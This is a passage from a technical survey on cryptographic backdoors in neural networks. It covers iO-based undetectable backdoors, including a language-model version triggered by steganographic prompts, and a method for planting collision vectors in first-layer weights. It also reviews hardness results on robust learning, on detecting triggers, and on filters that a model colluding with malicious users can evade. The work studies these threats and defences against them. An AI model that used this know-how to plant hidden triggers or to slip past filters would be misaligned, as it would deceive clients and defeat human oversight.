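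The signature plays no part in hiding the backdoor. It serves only to stop observers from reusing an s\* that they have seen.

However, the signature covers only the leading digits, so an observer can change one value of a triggered input by an amount below the network's precision. This formally violates non-replicability because the result counts as a new triggered input, although the new input has no practical use. The problem goes away if the definition treats inputs with the same leading digits as identical.

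iO hides the difference between two circuits only if they are the same size, and C̃ is larger than C because it also contains a generator and a signature verifier. Kalavasis and colleagues pad the length of the circuits' outputs but do not mention padding the number of gates. Without this, a client might recognise the backdoored model by its file size, so the honest trainer would also have to add enough useless gates to C to match the size of C̃.

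### Language models

In the extension to language models, the delivered network contains a complete honest model and a complete malicious one, and a secret string hidden in the prompt switches from the first to the second. Text has no low-order digits to hide the string in, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, a pair of rules for writing a string of bits into a prompt and reading it back. They do not construct one and only sketch a scheme in which deliberate typos encode the bits.

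Their definition requires only that reading recovers what was written. It does not require the altered prompt to look ordinary or keep its meaning, which matters if anyone reads the prompts. The proof that the backdoor is hidden in the weights does not need this property, because the hybrid argument works for any public reading rule. The iO assumption therefore serves to hide the backdoor in the model, while the steganography assumption serves to hide the trigger in the text.

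This version has no signature, so anyone who extracts the string from one prompt can use it in others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open what non-replicability should mean for text. The size problem is also much worse here, because the honest model would need as many useless gates as a second language model contains.

Kalavasis and colleagues name simple defences, such as adding noise to a classifier's input or using another language model to correct typos in the prompt, but they expect that modified backdoors could get around these defences.

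### The honest model must be obfuscated too

The theorem compares obfuscated models only with each other. A bank that ordered an ordinary network and received an obfuscated one would notice the obfuscation immediately. It could not tell whether the model had a backdoor, but it could refuse the model or ask for the plain network, in which the verifier would be easy to see. The theorem therefore matters to a client who accepts obfuscated models as normal.

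Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models, since weights can reveal trade secrets and training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as binaries without the source code. Their argument relies on virtual black-box obfuscation, which iO does not provide in general. The proof doesn't apply to the informal obfuscation that companies use today, and the paper leaves practical versions of the backdoor to future work.

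Unlike the Fourier backdoor, this one also requires the trainer's random numbers to stay secret, because a client who knew the honest circuit and the obfuscator's random numbers could rerun the obfuscation and compare the results.

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in the iO-based result are "more contrived and less natural" than the ones their theorem covers. But the iO-based result covers every way of training a network. Whether something weaker than iO would be enough is an open question.

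### The assumptions behind iO

For years nobody knew whether iO existed. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, using multilinear maps, which allow many multiplications on encoded numbers. Cryptanalysts then broke one proposed map after another, and in 2016 Miles, Sahai and Zhandry broke several obfuscators built on one of them. The situation changed with Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, who derived iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes:

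- **SXDH**, about elliptic-curve groups with a pairing. In such groups anyone can hide a number a as gᵃ, and a pairing allows one multiplication of hidden numbers, but not two in a row. SXDH states that, within each of the two groups that the pairing combines, nobody can tell the hidden product of two hidden numbers from a hidden random number.
- **Learning with errors (LWE)**, in a stronger form than ML-KEM needs. The modulus may exceed the errors by a factor of 2^(k^ε), where k is the length of the secret. For k = 1,000 and ε = ½, that is about 3 billion, compared with a few thousand in ML-KEM.
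- **Learning parity with noise (LPN)** modulo a large prime. In LWE, every equation has a small error. In LPN, most equations are exact and a few are completely wrong.
- **A pseudorandom generator in NC⁰**, in which every output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. The output must be polynomially longer than the seed, for example about 63,000 bits from a seed of 10,000.

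Roughly, the generator supplies the random bits that mask the obfuscated program's intermediate results, and each bit is a simple polynomial in the seed. LPN allows the obfuscator to publish most of the seed in disguised form, so that only a quadratic calculation on secret values remains. The pairing can handle this calculation because it can do exactly one multiplication.

In LPN, an attacker can pick as many equations as there are unknowns and hope that none contains an error. If the secret has ℓ entries and the error rate is 1/ℓ^δ, this succeeds after about exp(ℓ^(1−δ)) attempts. With ℓ = 1,000 and δ = ½, about one equation in 32 is wrong, and the attack needs about 10¹⁴ attempts. That is feasible, so the secret has to be much longer. The assumption allows this attack because it rules out only algorithms that are faster than subexponential.

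In 2022 Jain, Lin and Sahai removed LWE from the list of assumptions, so iO no longer depended on lattices. Their pairing assumption is DLIN, a close relative of SXDH. In 2024 Ragavan and colleagues replaced the NC⁰ generator with sparse LPN, in which each noisy equation modulo 2 involves only a few bits of the secret. The known attacks on sparse LPN need a very large number of equations, about 10¹⁰ when the secret has 10,000 bits and each equation involves five of them.

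| Construction | Pairing assumption | Other assumptions | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2020 | SXDH | LWE, LPN modulo a large prime, NC⁰ generator | Breaks SXDH |
| Jain and colleagues, 2022 | DLIN | LPN modulo a large prime, NC⁰ generator | Breaks DLIN |
| Ragavan and colleagues, 2024 | DLIN | LPN modulo a large prime, sparse LPN | Breaks DLIN |

Every assumption in the table has to hold with subexponential security. A proof fails if any one of its assumptions does, so a proof with fewer assumptions is better evidence. Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms and so breaks both pairing assumptions, while nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm for the others. The trainer can't replace an obfuscated model after delivery, just as it can't replace an ECDSA key, so the proof would no longer apply to the backdoor once a large quantum computer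 existed.

### Why ordinary hardness is not enough

Jain and colleagues state in their 2020 paper that the same assumptions, with only polynomial security, give functional encryption, which lets the owner of the data hand out a key that reveals one chosen function of an encrypted message and nothing else. The standard way of turning functional encryption into iO makes the obfuscated program a tree. At each level, a key turns an encryption of the input bits read so far into encryptions of the two possible continuations, so a program with N input bits has 2ᴺ branches.

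The security proof replaces one circuit with the other branch by branch. A detector could gain a little at each of the 2ᴺ steps, so its advantage per step must be far below 2⁻ᴺ. Polynomial hardness does not guarantee this, but subexponential hardness does if the keys are long enough. If breaking the scheme takes time 2^(λᶜ) for keys of length λ, then λᶜ must exceed N.

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with 8 bits per value, N is about 1.2 million. The keys would need more than a million bits with c = 1, and more than a trillion with c = ½. The backdoor proof uses iO once and needs only polynomial security. The stronger requirement comes from the known ways of building iO.

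### Lattice-based candidates

Because of the quantum threat, several groups have tried to build iO from lattices alone. Brakerski, Döttling, Garg and Malavolta published a candidate in 2020, and Gay and Pass, Wee and Wichs, and Devadas and colleagues had published others by 2021. Each candidate relies on LWE and on the further assumption that LWE stays hard when the attacker sees certain hints about the errors.

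The hints are dangerous because running the obfuscated program can reveal the exact value of some combination of the errors. The program has to cancel the random masks to produce a readable answer, and cancelling them can expose these values. An attacker who collects enough of these exact equations may be able to solve them with ordinary algebra, without finding a short lattice vector.

In 2021 Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to the assumptions of Gay and Pass and of Wee and Wichs. The counterexamples exploit the freedom those assumptions leave in how to write the circuits. The obfuscators themselves remained unbroken, but their security could no longer be based on those assumptions. In 2023 Jain, Lin, Lou and Sahai broke the assumption of Devadas and colleagues in polynomial time.

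By 2025, according to Hsieh, Jain and Lin, no post-quantum candidate still rested on a simple, unbroken assumption. They proposed a new assumption in which the hints are random and carry no obvious information about the errors. They also gave counterexamples to some versions of evasive LWE, a different assumption used by other recent obfuscation schemes. Also in 2025, Suegami and Bottazzi proposed a simpler obfuscator, Diamond iO, that relies on evasive LWE and a further new assumption. A few years without an attack would be weak evidence for any of these assumptions, because the earlier ones were broken so quickly.

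### How far iO is from use

Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in 2026 that iO is believed to exist under well-founded assumptions, but that constructions based on it are "concretely inefficient and remain far from practical". ResNet-18, a small image classifier by current standards, performs about 1.8 billion multiplications and additions per image, or about 10¹² logic gates at 8-bit precision. As a rough estimate, if each obfuscated gate required only one pairing, which takes roughly a millisecond on one processor core, classifying one image would take about 30 years. With the 301,057 copies that the conversion back to a network requires, it would take nearly 10 million years. Assuming one pairing per gate is very optimistic, because the known constructions run encryption algorithms inside other encryption algorithms.

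## Can a backdoor be hidden without any hardness assumption?

The checksum backdoor hides from queries without any hardness assumption. In a July 2026 paper at the ICML machine learning conference, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor for one class of networks that, up to a small error, hides without such an assumption even from a client who reads every weight. They proved that the backdoored and honest networks have almost the same probability distribution, so more computing power does not help a detector. They still assume that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, but only to show that nobody except the key holder can use the backdoor.

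### Making distant inputs look alike

The Fourier backdoor turns any input into a nearby one that gets the opposite answer, whereas the new backdoor turns any input x into a distant x′ that gets almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair δ-colliding if the outputs M(x) and M(x′) are at most δ apart.

Snoogle could use this key only to produce a second application that differs in every field but gets the same score. It could not sell loan approvals, because a refused applicant would stay refused. The key is dangerous in systems that have to detect differences, such as a filter that compares pictures with a list of banned ones. The key holder also cannot choose what x′ looks like, because it is x plus a multiple of one fixed random pattern.

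The theorem applies to networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a matrix A with m rows of n Gaussian weights, where n is the number of inputs and m is much smaller. Training leaves this layer unchanged.
2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they stretch every distance by a factor between two positive constants α and β.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, like the brightness levels of an image.

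Without the third condition, anyone could find perfect collisions. A has fewer rows than columns, so simple algebra gives vectors w with Aw = 0, and adding w to an input doesn't change the output. Vectors found this way almost never consist of small whole numbers.

The second condition excludes many common designs. An ordinary ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero, so Bogdanov and colleagues use the "leaky" version, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. No later layer may have fewer outputs than inputs, which rules out a classifier with ten output classes. They demonstrate their method on an embedding model, which turns each image into a vector for comparison with other images.

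### Planting the vector

The trainer wants a vector z with entries +1 and −1 for which Az is almost zero. Then A(x + z) = Ax + Az is almost equal to Ax, and the later layers give almost the same output. The procedure is short:

1. Choose z by n fair coin flips.
2. For each row, draw a Gaussian vector g, as an honest trainer would, and a tiny number b between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is about 2^(−n/m).
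3. Use the row a = g − ((⟨g, z⟩ − b)/n)·z. Its inner product with z is exactly b.

With n = 10,000 and m = 100, ⟨g, z⟩ typically has magnitude about 100. The correction therefore changes each weight by about 0.01, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1. It reduces this inner product to less than 10⁻²⁸ in every row. The trainer then trains the later layers as usual.

### Why unlimited computing power does not help

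Honest matrices also have such vectors. There are 2^10,000 possible sign vectors, and the probability that any one of them has an inner product with a given row below κ√n in absolute value is about 0.8κ. If κ is 2 · 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an honest matrix has on average about 10²⁰ sign vectors that work as well as z. A detector with unlimited time would find about as many in either network, so the trainer's only advantage is knowing one of them.

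The number of such vectors varies a little between matrices, and the planting procedure favours matrices that have more. Suppose half of all matrices had 90 of them and half had 110. The procedure would produce a matrix with 110 in 55% of cases, so a detector that counts the vectors would have an advantage of 0.05.

Most of the proof bounds this variation. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest advantage any detector can have. Bogdanov and colleagues show that this distance is at most of order √((m/n)·log(n/m)), plus a term that shrinks exponentially with m. They call a backdoor statistically undetectable if the distance tends to zero as the network grows.

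For the example network, ignoring the logarithm and constant factors, this limit is √(m/n) = 0.1.

An advantage of 0.1 is far from negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues also give a fast detector that nearly reaches the limit. Planting removes almost all variation along z, which lowers the sum of all squared weights by about m. In the example, the sum drops by 100 from about a million, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so the detector's advantage is about 0.03. Adding up the sums of 2,000 networks would raise it to 0.89. Changing the sizes does not make the advantage negligible, because it is of order √(m/n), which is one over a polynomial in n even with a single row.

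### What learning with errors protects

If anybody could find a vector like z, the key would be useless. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* describes one of the best known efficient methods for trying to find one. It goes through the columns of A one at a time and adds or subtracts each, whichever keeps the running total shorter. The total's length settles at about 0.63m, which is 63 in the example. Random signs give about 1,000, and the planted vector gives less than 10⁻²⁷.

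The same paper proves, under continuous LWE (CLWE), that no efficient method does much better. Put n CLWE vectors side by side as the columns of A, and put the n numbers that come with them in a list b. If they are real samples, b equals sᵀA + e modulo 1, where s is the secret and e the noise. Now suppose that someone finds a list x of small whole numbers for which Ax is tiny. Up to a whole number,

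⟨b, x⟩ = ⟨s, Ax⟩ + ⟨e, x⟩,

and both terms on the right are small. The value of ⟨b, x⟩ therefore lies close to a whole number. If b is random, ⟨b, x⟩ modulo 1 can be anything. Whoever finds x can tell the two cases apart and so solve CLWE. In the Fourier network each row is a CLWE sample and the detector has to recognise the pattern, while here each column is a sample and the collision finder does so.

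Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, reached a similar result directly from worst-case lattice problems. Given a lattice, they draw long Gaussian vectors, write them in terms of the lattice's basis, and keep only the fractional parts of the coefficients. These fractional parts are almost uniformly random, whatever the lattice. A solver that combines them into nearly zero also combines the Gaussian vectors into something very close to a lattice vector that is shorter than the basis vectors. Every step runs on an ordinary computer, unlike Bruna and colleagues' reduction to CLWE. However, the proof requires n to be a power of m, and the power grows as the result approaches what known algorithms achieve. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open the case where n is a constant multiple of m.

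These results concern honest Gaussian matrices, but the client has a backdoored one. The distance of 0.1 is too large to extend the results to backdoored matrices by itself, since an attacker who found collisions in 1% of backdoored networks might find none in honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use the Rényi divergence D, a stricter measure of how far apart two distributions are. An attacker who succeeds with probability p on backdoored networks succeeds with probability at least p²/e^D on honest ones. Since D is close to zero, a 1% success rate on backdoored networks implies a rate of at least about 0.01% on honest ones, which would still contradict the assumption.

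### Backdoor strength

Let δ₀ be the greatest distance between the outputs for x and x + z. Let δ₁ be a distance that is out of reach for everyone else, meaning that an efficient attacker without the key finds two inputs whose outputs are that close only with negligible probability. The strength of the backdoor is δ₁/δ₀, and the key is useful only if this exceeds 1. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about

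2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β/α),

up to constants and a small power of m. (The published δ₀ is too small by a factor of √n, but δ₁ is also smaller than it needs to be by the same factor, so the ratio is correct.)

For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the formula gives 2¹⁰⁰/1,000, or about 10²⁷, before dividing by β/α. The next table applies it to other sizes.

| Inputs n | Rows m | √(m/n) | Advantage of the sum-of-squares detector | 2^(n/m)/√(nm) |
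|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.009 | 10²⁹⁸ |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 150,528 (colour image, 224 × 224) | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 10⁴¹ |
| 784 (greyscale image, 28 × 28) | 256 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The number of rows, m, is also the dimension of the CLWE problem. A dimension of 100 is far below the 512 used in the smallest version of ML-KEM, so the colour image with m = 1,000 is more convincing.

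The strength falls quickly with depth. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 can multiply β/α by 100 in every layer. Even if all later weight matrices preserve distances exactly, ten layers reduce 10²⁷ to about 10⁷, and 14 reduce it to below 1. Computer arithmetic also limits the strength. The theorem allows as many digits as necessary, but ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers have about seven, so rounding hides differences of 10⁻²⁷.

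Even when the strength is high, collisions found without the key may still be close enough to use. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* analyses a second simple method, which takes a vector w with Aw = 0, scales it up and rounds it to whole numbers. Suppose w changes each of 10,000 pixels by about 40 brightness levels. Rounding then shifts each first-layer output by about 29, while a random change of the same size would shift it by about 4,000. Anyone can therefore alter a picture visibly while shifting the first layer's output by less than 1% of the usual amount. This may be enough to fool a system that compares embeddings, even though the key holder's collisions are vastly closer. The key's advantage is clearest when inputs have only a few possible values, because rounding is then too coarse.

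### The Fourier key is weaker than no key

For a backdoor that flips answers, the corresponding comparison is between the change the key holder makes to an input and the change someone without the key needs to make. Bogdanov and colleagues state that the Fourier backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has strength less than one, which means that an efficient attacker who has the weights but not the key can do better than the key holder. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

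They do not describe the attack, but the claim is plausible. The network's score can change completely over a much shorter distance than the key moves the input, and an attacker who reads the weights can compute the direction in which the score changes fastest and move the input that way.

The proof that the backdoor is hidden remains valid, but the CLWE assumption hides a way to change the network's output when anyone who can read the weights already has a better one. The key is still more convenient, because the same vector works on nearly every input and using it requires neither the weights nor any computation. A client who tested for ordinary adversarial examples and rejected every network that had them would probably reject the honest Fourier networks along with the backdoored ones, without needing to detect the backdoor.

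Showing that an undetectable backdoor makes a model more dangerous therefore requires a separate proof that the model is hard to fool without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether this holds for their constructions. The collision backdoor has such a proof, but for a less harmful kind of manipulation.

### Experiments on finding collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues planted a vector in matrices with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows, then ran three fast algorithms to look for competing vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1. One picks the shortest column, which means changing a single input by 1. The other two are the greedy method and the rounding method, taking the best of 100 runs for each. The figures in the table match the length of Ax divided by the length of x and by √n.

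| Rows m | Planted vector | Shortest column | Greedy | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector beats the best competitor by a factor of 200 million to 400 million, which the paper rounds to a strength of about 10⁹. At these sizes, the theorem's formula gives a strength of at most about 30. The experiments exceed this because they use a κ of about 10⁻⁹, far smaller than 2^(−n/m). An honestly generated matrix with 10 rows and 100 columns would have a sign vector this good with a probability of about 10⁻⁶¹. A detector that could try all 2¹⁰⁰ sign vectors would therefore almost never be wrong.

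Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that these matrices are no longer statistically undetectable. They consider it plausible that no efficient detector can distinguish these matrices from honest ones, which would be a new hardness assumption. They report that a normality test found nothing unusual in the rows of a backdoored matrix, but this is weak evidence because the test, like those of the Fourier implementation, does not search for the hidden vector.

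The lattice algorithm LLL is a more serious threat, because a very small κ makes z an unusually short lattice vector. In runs with up to 50 columns and n = (10/3)m, the paper reports that LLL failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). Beyond 50 columns, Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to stop LLL for any κ, but this is doubtful because LLL can also run in exact arithmetic. By the usual estimates, the planted vector in the matrix with 30 rows is about 100 times shorter than any unrelated vector in the lattice, and in 100 dimensions LLL normally finds a vector that is about five times shorter than the rest. These estimates are also inconsistent with the reported failures at smaller sizes, so the experiment needs repeating with higher precision.

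The real-data demonstration uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The first layer has 256 rows and 784 columns, the last case in the table of sizes, for which the theorem guarantees neither good hiding nor a strength above 1. A simple classifier on top of the embedding correctly labelled about 89% of test images, compared with at most 84% for linear models. Bogdanov and colleagues added a scaled-up z to make the altered images visibly different. They first compressed the brightness range to keep every pixel in bounds, which lowered the accuracy to 86.5%. They did not calculate the statistical distance for this network.

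### Proof of ownership

Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which the trainer keeps z as proof of having trained the network. Given z, anyone can check the claim without the weights by running the network on z and on the all-zero input and seeing whether the outputs are unusually close. Under the LWE assumption, nobody else can produce a vector that passes, even with all the weights. Once z is published, others can copy it, so it no longer proves who trained the network. The trainer could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the trainer knows z without revealing it.

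The theorem rules out forged proofs only for the exact network the trainer released, and someone who copies the network can change it. Suppose a thief picks a new random sign vector z′ and replaces every row a with a − (⟨a, z′⟩/n)·z′. In the example with 10,000 inputs, this changes each weight by about 0.01 and the first layer's outputs by about 1%. The vector z′ now passes the check perfectly, but the original z no longer does, because its inner product with a typical row has grown from less than 10⁻²⁸ to about 1.

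## Which assumptions do other impossibility results in machine learning rest on?

Theorists have proved that no efficient method exists for several tasks besides finding backdoors, including training a classifier that resists adversarial examples, recognising a backdoor trigger when someone uses it, and filtering a language model's prompts or outputs. Some of these proofs need no hardness assumption, and one needs four advanced cryptographic tools.

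### Robust classifiers that nobody can learn

A classifier is robust if it still answers correctly after an adversary changes the input by a limited amount. Robust image classifiers may be so rare because they exist but take too long to find. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to find if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

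Their warm-up example uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches n/2 random bits to n. Inputs of class 1 are outputs of the generator, and inputs of class 0 are random strings. With n = 1,000, the generator has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a random string lies within 100 bit flips of an output with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A classifier with unlimited time can search for an output within 50 flips of its input, so it almost always answers correctly even after an adversary flips any 50 bits. An efficient classifier can only guess, because doing better would break the generator.

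The robust classifier in this example is too slow to use. To get one that is fast but hard to find, Bubeck and colleagues use the generator of Blum, Blum and Shub, which works modulo a number N, the product of two large primes. Starting from a square modulo N, it repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 if that root is odd and 0 if it is even. For N = 77 and the starting value 4, the roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, and the output is 1, 1, 0, 0. Each root is quick to find using the factorization 77 = 7 × 11, but for large N nobody knows how to find the roots quickly without the factors. An input of class 1 consists of a seed, which fixes the starting value, and the bits the generator produces from that value. A classifier with the factors built in recomputes the bits and compares them with those in the input.

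Bubeck and colleagues then add one coordinate that reveals the class. This makes ordinary learning trivial, because a classifier can read that coordinate. If an adversary overwrites it, the learner has only the generator's output to work with. About n examples contain enough information to determine the robust classifier, so the learner is limited by computing time rather than data.

The proof assumes that quadratic residuosity is hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently tell squares modulo N from non-squares that pass a quick preliminary test. The assumption fails if factoring is easy, so a large quantum computer would break it.

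Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the construction's fast classifier needs an exact copy of the seed from which it recomputes the bits. If an adversary flips a few bits of a 2,048-bit seed, the classifier has to try every way of undoing the flips, which takes 1.4 billion attempts for three flips and about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for ten. Whether knowing the factors of N allows a faster method is an open problem in number theory. The construction works again if an error-correcting code protects each input, since the classifier can then correct the flipped bits first.

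Degwekar and colleagues also showed that one-way functions are enough to make a robust classifier hard to learn. Their task uses a pseudorandom function F_k with one output bit. Each example starts with its class, followed by an error-correcting encoding of a random string x and one more bit, which is F_k(x) for class 0 and the opposite for class 1. A classifier that knows k can ignore the first bit, correct errors in up to one eighth of the rest, and compare the decoded bit with F_k(x). An efficient learner without k cannot predict F_k on a new x, however many examples it has seen.

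The assumption is unnecessary if the task does not need an efficient robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues replace F_k with a function g that no efficient algorithm can predict. Such functions exist because there are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) yes-or-no functions of 100 bits and only about 2^(10⁹) programs of up to a billion bits, so for almost every function, none of these programs can predict it. However, generating the examples then also takes too long. For examples that a program can generate quickly, Degwekar and colleagues use a one-way permutation, but Bubeck and colleagues' warm-up, with the class written in front, needs only a one-way function.

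### What an unlearnable task would give cryptographers

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose some classifier is right on at least 90% of the examples of each class, however an adversary changes them within the limit. Suppose also that a single efficient adversary can change the examples so that every efficiently learned classifier is right at most 60% of the time. Then one-way functions exist.

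The proof applies P to the examples of both classes. The robust classifier outputs "class 1" on at least 90% of the changed examples of class 1 and on at most 10% of those of class 0, so the two distributions of changed examples are at least 0.8 apart. No efficient algorithm achieves a gap above 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. By a well-known theorem, any two distributions that are far apart but hard to distinguish yield a one-way function.

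That theorem also requires an efficient program for generating the examples. Degwekar and colleagues mention this condition in their proof outline but not in the formal statement. Without it, applying the theorem to their own task with the unpredictable function g would prove that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P ≠ NP. The condition matters for photographs, since no known program provably generates them with the right probabilities.

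Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying images produced a one-way function, so they suggest that an efficient algorithm can probably find a robust classifier for any natural task that has one. There is reason to doubt this guess, because hard problems also turn up outside cryptography. For example, planted clique, whose hardness would also yield one-way functions, began as a question about random graphs.

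The converse also covers only a strong kind of failure, in which a single adversary defeats every efficiently learned classifier without seeing the classifier. Real attacks usually tailor the change in the input to the model they target. Degwekar and colleagues explain that a standard argument turns such attacks into one adversary that defeats all classifiers running in time T, but this adversary needs more time than T. A one-way function must be faster to compute than to invert, so the argument does not produce one.

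The unlearnable task gives public-key encryption if the sender can generate new examples and someone can create the task together with its robust classifier. To encrypt a bit, the sender draws an example of that class and applies P, and the receiver decrypts with the robust classifier. A second task of Degwekar and colleagues, based on learning with errors (LWE), meets both conditions. Its class 0 examples are exact LWE equations, and its class 1 examples are the same equations shifted by half the modulus. A learner can solve exact equations and produce new ones, but once the adversary adds small errors, only someone with the secret matrix created along with the task can still tell the classes apart. In this task, a learner can therefore learn the data but not a robust classifier, assuming that LWE or its binary relative, learning parity with noise, is hard.

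### Signatures that protect a classifier

Hardness can also help the defender. Goldwasser and colleagues used digital signatures to let only a key holder fool a model. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses them to stop efficient attackers from fooling a classifier. The construction starts from any task with a classifier that has adversarial examples, and attaches to each input x a signature on x and the matching verification key. The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input if the check fails.

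Each example has its own key pair. If all examples shared one key pair, the learner would have to receive the verification key separately from the data, and only someone with the signing key could generate examples. But because each example contains its own verification key, an attacker could replace that key with their own and sign whatever they like. Garg and colleagues prevent this by encoding the verification key with an error-correcting code.

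Suppose that each image comes with a 512-bit signature and a 257-bit key, which an error-correcting code stretches to 100,000 bits so that the key can be recovered after 10,000 bit flips. An efficient attacker who flips fewer bits can neither replace the key nor sign a changed image. An attacker with unlimited time can flip the few bits that fool the original classifier and forge the signature with at most 512 more flips. Adversarial examples therefore exist close to the input, but finding them requires breaking the signature scheme.

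Garg and colleagues assume exponentially hard one-way functions so that the length of their signatures grows only as a power of log n, where n is roughly the size of the input. Subexponential hardness would also be enough. With ordinary one-way functions, a short key still allows signatures of n^0.1 bits, so the gap between the two kinds of attacker would be smaller but still large.

A second construction is for classifiers that must always give an answer, such as one that reads traffic signs. Inputs of class 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs of class 0 carry copies of an invalid one. An efficient attacker can neither destroy all the valid copies nor forge a new one, so the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a valid signature and turn every 0 into a 1, making the classifier wrong half the time.

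Results like these require some computational hardness. Garg and colleagues show that if efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, then a program can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. Each formula encodes whether the classifier gets some input near a given input wrong. This is weaker than the existence of one-way functions, because the program need not produce solutions along with the formulas. It is not known whether one-way functions follow, or whether hardness can protect an unmodified task such as image classification.

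### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The undetectable backdoors defeat a client who has to judge a model in advance. The client may do better by waiting for an input and asking whether that input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class, for example all decision trees of a certain size.
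2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It has to differ from f at x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f\* and x\*, and has to decide which. The defender can read the function's full description.

The trigger has to be random and unknown when the attacker chooses f. Otherwise the attacker could choose an f that already has a backdoor and then remove it, so the function labeled clean would be the one with the backdoor.

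A defender with unlimited time almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of answers. The defender trains new functions on examples labelled by the suspect function, then checks whether most of them agree with it on the input in question. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, this defence is efficient too.

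Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The attacker's function f is an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function F_K with one output bit. The backdoored program contains a punctured key, which computes F_K everywhere except at x\*, and stores the opposite of F_K(x\*) as its answer for x\*. In the tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, the punctured key for 128-bit inputs consists of the 128 values that branch off the path to x\*.

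The proof uses an intermediate program that contains the punctured key and stores the correct answer for x\*. This program computes the same function as f, so iO makes the obfuscated versions of the two indistinguishable. The last step flips the stored answer. An efficient adversary who has only the punctured key cannot distinguish F_K(x\*) from a random bit, so it cannot tell which of the two answers the program stores. One-way functions are enough for this step, since puncturable pseudorandom functions can be built from them.

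Without obfuscation, a defender could read the program and see that it treats one input specially. Nobody knows whether an assumption weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would be enough. Some assumption is needed, because if P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could learn these circuits by finding a small one that fits the examples, and the learned circuits would provide a defence.

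The result also depends on how rich the class is. For decision trees and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues give a defence that flags every input that reaches a very deep leaf, and it is as fast as evaluating the tree once. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a depth of 20 or more with probability at most 0.1%. If f and f\* differ on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, the leaves that x\* reaches in the two trees must have a combined depth of at least 40. The leaf in the original tree is almost always shallower than 20, so the leaf in the backdoored tree is almost always deeper than 20. The question is open for circuits of logarithmic depth, which lie between decision trees and general circuits.

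### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter is a separate program that checks prompts before they reach a language model, or answers before they reach the user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that can query the model but not inspect its weights. Its main theorem states that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of prompts that lead this model to harmful answers, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

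The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a fixed, moderately large amount of computation. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the first one in 1996, based on repeated squaring modulo a product of two primes. In the proof, the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not, so the model can recognise what the filter cannot. A filter with as much time as the model could also solve it, so the assumption concerns exact amounts of time, whereas one-way functions have to resist every polynomial-time algorithm.

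Two further theorems cover every polynomial-time filter under assumptions that Ball and colleagues consider weaker, but both require a model that actively cooperates with malicious users. The first assumes only one-way functions and requires the model and the sender of the harmful prompts to share a secret key. The second assumes public-key encryption and gives the model a public key, which the filter may also know.

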